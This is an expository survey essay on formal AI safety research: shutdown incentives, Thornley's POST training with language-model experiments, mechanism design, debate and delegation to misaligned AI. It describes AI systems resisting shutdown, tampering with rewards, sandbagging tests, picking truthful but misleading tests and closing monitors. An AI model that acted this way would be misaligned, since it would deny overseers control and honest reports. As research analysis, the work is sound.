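These arguments depend on working out what an agent would gain by influencing something, such as a button or the person who presses it. *Causal influence diagrams* let a designer check for such incentives without knowing the exact probabilities or utilities. A diagram shows the agent's decisions, the events that matter and the agent's utility, with arrows showing what influences what. An arrow into a decision means the agent observes whatever the arrow comes from before deciding.

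In *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021), Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues proved simple rules for reading diagrams with one decision. An agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* over X, meaning a reason to influence X as a way of raising its utility, only if some path of arrows runs from its decision through X to its utility. Take a system that chooses which posts to show and earns a reward for clicks:

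Posts shown → User's later opinions → Clicks

A system rewarded for a user's clicks may gain by changing the user's opinions, because those opinions affect what the user clicks. The designer could instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system can't affect those original opinions, and its reward no longer depends on the later ones, so it has no reason to manipulate them.

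For an off switch, a designer wants the agent to respond to the human's instruction without having a reason to influence it. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, defines a shutdown problem as a diagram that contains this path:

First decision → Human's instruction → Decision to obey → Shutdown → Utility

Shutdown is separate from the decision to obey because an agent might switch itself off but leave its subagents running, like the machinery on the building site. The diagram also shows that the problem is hard because the agent's first decision can affect the instruction, and the instruction must affect what follows for the switch to be useful. So the designer can't remove the path from the first decision through the instruction, as was possible with the posts. Utility indifference leaves the path in place and adds a correction term meant to cancel its effect.

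The method makes the designer's assumptions easy to inspect, but the designer must supply them. If an arrow is left out because nobody realized that posts could affect opinions indirectly, the diagram will show no incentive even though one exists. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether a particular agent has one depends on its utilities and beliefs.

### Three theorems about useful agents

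The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether the difficulty goes away if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires that an agent shut down when somebody presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley then proves three theorems showing that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often tamper with the button.

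The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these choices change only the chance of a press. It assumes, roughly, that the agent looks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, ranks options consistently whatever else is on offer, and doesn't mind tampering in itself. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one.

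An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent can seldom lack a preference. For example, an agent might run for a short or long time, discover between 0 and 5 facts, and prefer more facts to fewer for a given running time. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 facts, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to the long run with 3, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in a short run. Of the 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

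Tampering usually takes time and effort, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows that patience, which makes an agent more useful, also makes it willing to give up more to tamper. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as a useful agent should. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether people switch it off at the start of tomorrow or at the end of a day in which it finds nothing. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101.

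The theorems are useful as a checklist, since an agent that never tampers must violate at least one of their conditions. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself. Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block the shutdown button might still build a decoy button, enlist another agent or talk people out of pressing the real one. Developers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or only to avoid those particular tricks. They also couldn't tell whether the aversion was strong enough to survive an unusually attractive opportunity to tamper.

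Thorstad thinks the first theorem describes the wrong situation, one in which nobody has yet asked the agent to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but when its owner says "drop it", the dog prefers to drop it. An urgent request to shut down should likewise make an agent think that continuing might be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them. If so, an imperfectly aligned agent might still stop when it matters most.

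This is a fair account of many agents that people might build, and it shows that the theorems alone don't establish a danger of catastrophe. But it assumes that the agent cares enough about what people want, and designers ask for an off switch in case that assumption is false.

### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley proposes dropping *completeness*, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law.

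*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent prefers a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but has no preference between any long run and any short one. The second theorem's reasoning does not apply to this agent because it relies on "no preference" meaning indifference.

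Together with other conditions, POST implies that the agent never gives up earnings to shift probability between running times. Suppose people will switch an agent off early with probability 0.5, and it earns 4 if they do and 10 if they don't. By giving up 1, it can cut the probability of an early shutdown to 0.1.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
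| Pay 1 to make early shutdown unlikely | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent interferes with the shutdown button because doing so has an expected value of 8.4, compared with 7 for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible running time. Leaving the button alone is better if shutdown comes early (4 against 3) or late (10 against 9), so the agent leaves it alone.

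Thornley and four co-authors first tried to train this behaviour in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row (32 in the later experiments), and its reward for a running time falls if it has already chosen it too often. The agent's best strategy is to choose the running time at random and do as well as possible within whichever one it chooses.

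On grids not used in training, the neural networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 0 means always choosing the same running time and 1 means choosing evenly between two. On average, they collected 74% of the coins available for the running time they chose. That was 11% or 18% better than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this improvement.

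They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written scenarios. The models chose between a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. The harder test used scenarios of a new kind, in which a model could pay to make an early shutdown less likely, as in the example above. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
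|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios in which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to a situation the models hadn't been trained on. But the trained Qwen model still assigned an average probability of 30% to paying, which would be far too high for a system with many chances to interfere with its off switch. These probabilities also come directly from answers to multiple-choice questions, which are weaker evidence than the behaviour of an agent at work with a real opportunity to resist.

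The theory also has a gap, because it rules out resisting shutdown only when the agent must give something up to do so. For instance, closing a monitoring program might both speed up a real agent's work and make the agent harder to stop. As the theory predicts, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent in a control test where it could influence shutdown without giving anything up, and it favoured influencing shutdown where doing so improved its score for every running time. The trained Llama model was reluctant to influence shutdown even in those cases, which is safer but is not what the training was meant to produce.

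Subagents are a problem here too. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one reply concedes that POST by itself doesn't stop an agent from creating them. It adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that making a capable subagent that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process. An agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown also won't give anything up to hide its actions, so people would probably notice what it was doing.

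Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. Comparing outcomes one running time at a time resembles arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will wish you had kept the money. That argument ignores the effect of paying on whether you go to jail. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button for a longer run and collect 1,000. A conventional agent presses the button every time. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 500.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score, because that score compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

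The agent is designed to ignore its influence over how long it runs, because that influence would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Whether this limitation is acceptable depends on the job. It matters little if people decide how long the system runs and the system only has to use that time well. It matters much more for an agent whose work includes keeping itself running, such as a space probe that has to ration its own power.

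### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi keeps utilities but doesn't combine everything into one reward. Nayebi first proves that, for a certain class of environments, no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment. In these environments the agent can switch itself off and receive 0 from then on, or it can tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. If the normal maximum is 1 and the agent values each step at 90% of the one before, a lifetime of perfect work is worth 10. Tampering for a constant reward of 3 is worth 27 from the next step on, which is more than the agent could get by working or shutting down. The proof applies to agents that count tampered reward as real reward. An agent that judged tampering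 by its original goals might have no reason to do it.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The agent weights them so that no gain in a lower-priority utility can make up for a loss in a higher-priority one. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation, even if the agent has learned each utility with some error.

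*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences, so the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it. With non-Archimedean utilities, one good can rank so far above another that no amount of the lesser good compensates for losing the greater.

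Strict priority deals with the construction software that saved a little time by making machines nobody could stop, because no amount of time saved could outweigh access to the switch. But designers still have to define deference, truthfulness and impact well enough for a machine to learn them, so they still face the problem of writing the right requirement. Strict priority can also be too strong. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If each check makes the switch even slightly more certain to work, an agent that ranks the switch absolutely above its task will always prefer another check to doing the task, unless its designers specify how much certainty is enough.

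## Incentives between people and strategic AI systems

An employer cannot choose what an employee wants, so it offers pay, sets rules and decides which reports to believe. Economists use the term *mechanism design* for choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. Corrigible designs are meant to give an agent the right preferences. In several newer agendas, researchers instead look for rules that would make an AI system's best choice safe for people even if its preferences may be wrong or unknown.

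The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds such work through its Alignment Project, which it describes as a fund of over £27 million that usually makes grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The fund exists because AISI thinks today's methods of training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for more powerful systems. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects should address either how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try to.

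UK AISI includes economics and game theory in its agenda because it hopes that treating AI agents as strategic players will lead to methods that keep working as the agents become more capable. A safeguard that relies on a model being too weak to cheat will fail when the model improves, but one that leaves the model nothing to gain by cheating might still work.

### Truthful reports that mislead

Information design studies what a well-informed party will choose to reveal to someone who has to act on it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must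 report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
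|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Probability of guilt, given the result | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of 100 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She makes no error of reasoning, because her beliefs still average out to the original probability of guilt: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But she reaches the right verdict in only 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor.

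An AI system that writes a program and chooses its tests is in a similar position to the prosecutor. If it wants people to accept its work, it can pick tests that every correct program and many faulty ones pass, then report the results truthfully. Training a model never to say anything false would not prevent this. The prosecutor's strategy depends on his duty to report honestly. If he could say whatever he liked, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him.

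*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much a person can gain from an AI adviser with different goals. The person wants to answer a series of yes-or-no questions correctly. The AI knows the answers but wants the person to say "yes" as often as possible. If the person would average 7 out of 10 without help, they can average at most 8.5 when the AI reports in whatever way suits it best, which closes half the gap to a perfect score. If the answers are statistically independent, the person gains nothing. Correlations can help, because what the AI reveals about one question is evidence about others. In one example with six questions, the person's score rises by about 26%.

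The judge could do better by committing in advance to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best test then points to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and only about 3 innocent ones, and she is right in about 97 cases out of 100. The commitment has to be binding, because she would have to acquit a defendant she thought 60% likely to be guilty, even though convicting would be the better choice by then. This is the same conflict between a good policy and a good act that arises with blackmail. UK AISI asks for mechanisms that improve what a deceptive AI chooses to reveal, and suggests restricting the form of its messages as one possibility.

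### Debate as a game

Another way to get more information is to have a second AI system argue against the first. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the two systems take turns trying to persuade a human judge. The hope is that each will expose the other's misleading arguments, including ones the judge would not have noticed alone.

The courtroom example shows why this could work. Suppose a defence lawyer can order any test that the prosecutor can, and wants an acquittal every time. After the prosecutor's test, 60 defendants face conviction, each with a 0.5 probability of guilt. The defence orders a decisive test for them, which clears the 30 who are innocent. The defence would prefer the judge to learn nothing, because she would then acquit everyone, but in that case the prosecutor would order the decisive test to convict the guilty. Whenever the judge is unsure,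 one lawyer gains by removing the doubt, so the only stable outcome is full disclosure, which lets the judge decide every case correctly.

The argument holds only if there is a decisive test that the judge can understand, and a hard technical question may not have one. The opponents must also have opposing goals, which two copies of one model may not. UK AISI asks under what assumptions debate fails, and points out that developers, unlike those who employ human lawyers, can alter an AI's goals in response to what it says. A model that knows it is in training might therefore argue in whatever way protects its current goals instead of trying to win.

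*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies competing AI advisers that need not be direct opponents. Its main condition, as Yachbes and Tardos summarise it, is that the person's utility function must be close to a weighted average of the advisers'. Competition can then serve the person about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser would. For example, someone who cares equally about cost and speed might consult one system that optimises only for cost and another that optimises only for speed. But if all the available systems share a bias, such as a tendency to flatter the user, no weighted average cancels it. Shared biases are likely when companies train models on much the same text with similar methods.

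### Rewarding an agent whose options are unknown

UK AISI also wants safety schemes that still work when an AI can do things nobody anticipated. It starts from Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), which considers an employer that knows only some of the things an agent could do. The employer sees only the agent's output, cannot pay less than zero, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

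A *linear contract* pays the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is one third, and the employer knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 on average. The employer can reason as follows:

1. The agent can earn 400 from the known action.
2. If it does something else, that must be worth at least 400 to the agent.
3. The employer keeps two thirds of the output, twice what it pays, so it gets at least 800 on average.

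Other contracts can be more fragile. Suppose the known action produces 1,600 and costs the agent 400 in effort. A bonus of 500 for reaching 1,600 leaves the agent 100 ahead and the employer with 1,100. But the agent may discover a gamble that takes no effort and produces 1,600 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns the agent 125 on average, so it gambles, and the employer's average falls to 275. If the agent instead received half of the output, the gamble would earn it 200 on average and the known action 800 − 400 = 400, so it would stick with the known action.

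Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. The employer knows only the minimum that the agent can secure for itself, and paying the agent a fixed share of output is the most effective way to turn this into a minimum for the employer. The best share is the square root of the ratio of the action's cost to its output, here √(400/1,600) = ½, which guarantees the employer 400. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* finds that linear contracts remain the best kind even if the employer can choose among contracts at random.

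The guarantee fails if one of the unknown options is catastrophic. For example, an agent paid the one-third share might discover a shortcut that produces 1,500 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 1,000,000 in the other. The agent receives 500 when the shortcut works and nothing when it doesn't, an average of 495, so it prefers the shortcut to the known action. The employer's average is 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,010. Because the agent doesn't share in the loss, its earnings no longer set a minimum for the employer's.

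Carroll's model avoids this by setting the worst possible output at zero. An employer facing a possible loss of 1,000,000 could restore the link by paying the agent a third of everything above that level, but the agent would then collect over 333,000 for producing nothing. Unlike Carroll's employer, an AI developer can freely give a large negative reward. But this deters only an agent that expects the penalty and cares about it, and a developer can't train an agent to do so by letting the catastrophe happen. Carroll also warns that the model doesn't suit agents that might gain enormously from harmful actions, such as stealing all the output. UK AISI therefore asks which mechanism is best when making a system less likely to cause harm also makes it less useful.

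An AI may also hide what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which was funded by an Alignment Project grant, considers this problem for a developer who uses test results to decide how much freedom to give a model. A capable model can fail a test on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*, but a weak model can't pass a test that is beyond it. If the more capable models are also the better aligned ones, the developer can give more freedom to those that pass, because the badly aligned models can't fake a pass. In the simple cases the paper analyses, the developer then does as well as if it had known each model's abilities and preferences from the start. If the more capable models are the worse aligned ones, the developer would like to restrict those that pass, but they can fail deliberately to escape the restrictions. The developer can then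 do no better than to give every model the same permissions, whatever its test results.

A developer who knows exactly how an AI is biased can cancel the bias with a reward. Suppose the right price for a product is 50, and an AI's utility is minus the square of the distance between the price it sets and 53. If the developer subtracts 6 for every unit of price, the AI's best choice becomes 50. Bergemann and colleagues show that a weaker AI that can observe the bias could choose the correction, even if it has an unknown bias of its own within known limits. It would choose from a menu of reward schemes, each of which would tempt the stronger AI into an extreme action if the correction were wrong. This gives the weaker AI a reason to choose honestly. The approach works in theory, but an honest mistake by the weaker AI would also sometimes trigger the extreme action, so the deterrent is dangerous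 where extreme actions can be catastrophic.

### When equilibrium is a poor forecast

Most of these results describe an equilibrium. UK AISI's third area, bounded rationality, concerns how far real systems will depart from it. Researchers can extrapolate from current models, but these are weaker than the systems they worry about. They can also calculate what a perfect reasoner would do, although no real system reasons perfectly, or find the best strategy for an agent with limited computing power. UK AISI is looking for further approaches, perhaps from behavioural economics, that give different predictions from these.

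An equilibrium can be hard even to compute. Yachbes and Tardos cite 2024 work on settings where several advisers each choose what to reveal. In general, finding one adviser's best response is NP-hard, and finding an equilibrium belongs to another class of problems that computer scientists think have no fast general solution. A trained model may therefore settle on behavior that isn't an equilibrium, so equilibrium analysis can make a scheme look safer or less safe than it is. A scheme that would deter a perfect reasoner might not deter a model that misjudges its chances of getting caught. Conversely, a scheme might look unsafe only because of a strategy too complicated for any real model to find.

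People's limits matter as much as the AI's. The judge in the courtroom example fully accounts for how the prosecutor designed the test. If she took every result at face value, he would choose a test that always points to guilt. She would then convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30, which is far worse than if she had ignored him. Guarantees such as those of Yachbes and Tardos assume that the person never makes this mistake.

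An agent can also respond badly to a sensible contract because it misunderstands the world. Suppose a task costs an agent 30 and pays 100 for success, which it would achieve half the time. The expected payment is 50, but if the agent believes it would succeed only 20% of the time, it expects 20 and refuses. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) proposes that the employer learn the agent's beliefs from how it responds and design later contracts around them. This approach assumes that the employer's model of the world is correct, which is less likely when the agent is more capable than the people who employ it.

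### Deciding what to delegate

People pay financial advisers because the advice is worth more than the fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to when a person should hand over a decision to an AI, given uncertainty about how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what options it has that the person lacks.

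They first consider a person willing to delegate every possible decision. If the AI certainly shares the person's values, this willingness is equivalent to *total trust*:

E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

For a person to delegate decisions in general to an AI that shares their values, learning that the AI expects a plan to earn at least $100 must lead the person to expect at least $100 too. If the AI's values may differ, the condition is much stricter. On learning the AI's beliefs and values, the person would have to agree with its preferences between all available actions. The proof relies on the fact that a single disagreement is enough to make delegation harmful. If the person would prefer A to B and the AI would choose B, the person loses by delegating the choice between A and B, so general delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

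Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not contain. If he shared Alice's payoffs, she would average 2.33 by letting him decide. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, which makes him too eager or too reluctant to open it. This reduces Alice's average under delegation to 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets on her own, so she should decide for herself.

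Delegating can be worthwhile when the agent has access to more options. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values. Alice has access to three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut, so she averages 0.67 per box. Bob has access to the same three boxes and two better ones, worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9. Alice would still gain from delegating if Bob kept 1 per box for himself, although his interests would no longer match hers. Access to more options can also make delegation worse, since an AI may have harmful options that the person would never have faced.

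Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases with a score that subtracts gains from losses and counts every good bet turned down as a loss. When Alice and Bob face the same bets, minimising this score is the same as maximising the average payoff. When they face different bets, the score penalises whoever turns down more good bets, even if that person earns more overall. The average payoff is then the safer guide, though both measures favour Bob here.

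The model explains why people can reasonably use imperfectly aligned systems for some tasks and still refuse to hand over everything. It needs estimates of accuracy, values and reach, but doesn't supply them. People can form these estimates by trial and error when the stakes are low, but Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

### What has reached training

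Developers already use game theory to train language models, mostly for a different purpose. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. The strongest theory in this area concerns human preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. Whichever answer a scoring system ranks first, raters prefer another answer to it.

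*Nash learning* replaces the score with a game between two versions of a model, each trying to produce the answer that raters prefer. In this example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a model that always answers A, this strategy wins with probability (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5, and the same holds for B and C. In general, if developers leave out the penalties they often add to keep a model close to its starting point, the equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any alternative. Some algorithms provably converge to this equilibrium. The guarantee covers only what raters prefer, so its value depends on their judgement.

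Other methods train an attacker that writes harmful prompts against a defender that learns to resist them, or let a language model move first and a reward model respond. Some researchers also apply mechanism design to the raters. If a developer averages two people's ratings and one person reports 2, the other can bring the average to 6 by reporting 10, even if their true rating is 6. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that reward truthful reports. The debate methods that Cai and colleagues cover improve a model's answers during use, without retraining the model.

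Cai and colleagues find that attacker–defender and similar methods often need a lot of computation and are sensitive to the details of training. They also find that guarantees are weaker for long-term and social interaction than for learning from preferences. More important for UK AISI's question, the players in most of these games are models whose objectives the developer wrote. The games are for training a model, and their theorems don't show how to bargain with a finished model that has hidden goals.

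### Whether a trained model has a utility function

Incentives work on an agent with consistent preferences, which a trained model may not have. It might choose differently when someone rewords the question, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks may behave like this. They reply that if it is hard to justify handing every decision even to a transparent, rational agent, it will be harder still to justify handing them to an opaque one. That is a good defence of their negative result, but it doesn't support the examples in which delegation is worthwhile, because those rely on predicting what the agent will choose.

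A further difficulty is that training reward affects a model differently from how a wage affects a worker. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that treats a reward model as a contract, and reward hacking as the result of a contract that doesn't cover every case. But a worker reads a contract and decides how to respond, whereas training changes the model itself. The finished model may have habits that earned reward during training without seeking reward now.

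Bergemann and colleagues answer that "preferences" can simply be a compact description of stable choices, whatever happens inside the model. They cite a 2023 study in which GPT models often passed economists' tests of consistency, and a 2025 study in which larger models had more consistent preferences. They also expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. Finally, selection can produce the same behaviour even if the model doesn't understand the incentive. If developers retrain models whenever they catch them misbehaving, only the misbehaviour they don't catch will survive.

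These replies justify using economic models to look for ways a safety scheme might fail, but they are less convincing as a basis for guarantees. Bergemann and colleagues accept that an AI model's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. A company whose model receives millions of different prompts would then need to know the model's preferences under each one.

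*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds to a contract instead of assuming that it chooses the best response. For example, a developer could offer a model more computing time for admitting its mistakes and see whether admissions increase. If they don't, the offer isn't an incentive for that model, even if the theory predicts that it should be. If admissions do increase, the developer still has to check that the model responds the same way in situations that don't look like tests.

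## Why the agendas call formal work necessary, and the case against

The doubt about whether a trained model has stable preferences is part of an older dispute over whether building safe agents requires a formal theory of agents. Soares and Fallenstein argued that when errors could kill people, some of the theory has to come before the applications. Russell and colleagues claimed only that theory might help make capable systems more reliable. Most of the criticism has been of Soares and Fallenstein's stronger claim, and some of it has come from people who once promoted the research.

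### The argument from testing

The reasoning behind the stronger claim runs roughly as follows:

1. A system more capable than its designers will meet situations that nobody tested and find plans that nobody imagined.
2. Some mistakes in those situations would be catastrophic, so the designers need to be confident in the system before they switch it on.
3. Tests give evidence only about situations like the ones in the tests.
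4. The designers therefore need to understand why the system will behave well in general.
5. To understand that, they must be able to state exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve.
6. For an agent that acts inside a complicated world, nobody can yet state the problem.

The conclusion is that researchers should work out the statement before anyone builds such a system.

Simple statistics support the third premise. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures, a standard rule of thumb says the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. With a limit that high, there could still be up to 30,000 failures if people use the system 100 million times. The limit also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system, so it doesn't apply to kinds of situations that the sample left out. Tests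 have become harder to interpret, too, because some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the arguments on both sides. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker for the view that the danger is unreal. He argues that people competent enough to design advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it, and that an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe would also understand what its instructions meant. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises count against the first argument, since the fault lay partly in how people had set up the test. An objection to the second is that a system can understand an instruction without aiming to follow it.

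The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is easier to dispute. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it worked. Designers can also reduce the confidence they need by limiting what a system can do or by having people approve its actions. Soares and Fallenstein would answer that aspirin does not look for unexpected ways to reach a goal, as the evolutionary search did when it turned the circuit into a radio. That is a good reason to want more than a record of past success, but it doesn't yet show that a theory of ideal agents is what is missing.

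### What game trees did for chess

Soares and Fallenstein defend the fifth premise with the history of computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. The argument seemed sound until Claude Shannon described an idealised solution in 1950.

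Shannon's solution treats the game as a branching tree of moves and replies. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two possible replies leave White 3 points ahead or 5 points behind. After B, they leave White 1 point ahead or level. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and White should play B. Working backwards like this from every possible end of the game gives the best move in any position.

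No computer can search the whole tree, but the tree defines what a practical program approximates. A program that looks six moves ahead and then estimates who is winning uses a shortened tree, and its designers can ask when those estimates might lead to bad moves. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in any such shortcut without first understanding trees. For safe AI, they want both an understanding of the abstract problem and an explanation of why we should expect a particular practical system to solve it. They began with the abstract problem because the explanation had to wait until practical systems existed.

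The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess define winning, while an agent in the world has no equivalent of checkmate. A better theory of counterfactuals would not supply one. People also trust today's chess programs mainly because they win. But a hidden flaw in a chess program can only lose a game, and Soares and Fallenstein restrict their claim to applications where a failure would do much more harm.

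Soares and Fallenstein also warned that developers might build generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to use them safely. This was one reason they chose topics that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to cover. Their prediction has held up well so far. Current systems prove theorems and write large programs, although nobody has a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals or of embedded agents. Soares and Fallenstein would see this as the dangerous situation they described, while a critic would see it as evidence that the theory matters little. The critic is right that systems can become capable without the theory, but that doesn't show they can be used safely without it.

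### Four versions of the claim

People who defend this research do not all expect the same thing from it. Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases for highly reliable agent design:

- *Incidental utility*: the research teaches something useful about safety, whether or not other research would teach more. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, has argued that studying decision theory helps people understand failures that flawed decision procedures could cause.
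- *Deconfusion*: researchers are confused about concepts such as agency and counterfactuals, and have little hope of making advanced AI safe until they are less so. The work need not end in an exact theory.
- *Precise specification*: the research will produce a theory of rational agency exact enough for people to build a safe agent from it.
- *Prediction*: the research will produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even if the agent is a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

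The precise specification case requires only that people can understand and predict at least one advanced system, while the prediction case requires that they can do so for every such system, which is far more demanding. Only the incidental utility case allows for safe AI without this research.

MIRI's researchers have mostly argued for deconfusion. Yudkowsky compared aligning AI without a better understanding of agency to building a Moon rocket without calculus. Demski wrote in 2018 that there was probably no true decision theory to discover, but that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about what they were studying. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for prediction, although some critics seem to attribute that view to MIRI's researchers. John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, does defend it. He compares the theory he wants to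 statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws that govern single molecules, but without which nobody could work out much of interest about a gas.

One objection to the case for precise specification is that no sufficiently exact theory exists. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support several further layers of reasoning. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to reason from one person's preferences to trade, then to whole markets, and then to inflation. If each of four such steps has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the work on FairBot, expects the details of good reasoning to be messy, in which case there may be no elegant theory to find.

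These objections do not defeat the case for deconfusion, because it does not depend on an exact theory, but it is hard to say what would count as success. Research on machine learning also makes people less confused, as the researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out, and may do so faster. The shutdown problem is probably the best evidence in deconfusion's favour. In 2015 Soares and colleagues took the vague wish that an AI should let people turn it off, replaced it with five conditions, and showed that an attractive proposal failed some of them. The conditions gave later researchers a definite goal, though nobody has built a system known to meet all five.

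Wei Dai later stopped working on decision theory, partly out of concern that the research could speed up AI capabilities more than it helped safety. That concern looks less pressing now, because the recent gains in capability came from training large networks and had little to do with the foundations of decision theory. Critics cite the same fact to argue that the research is irrelevant.

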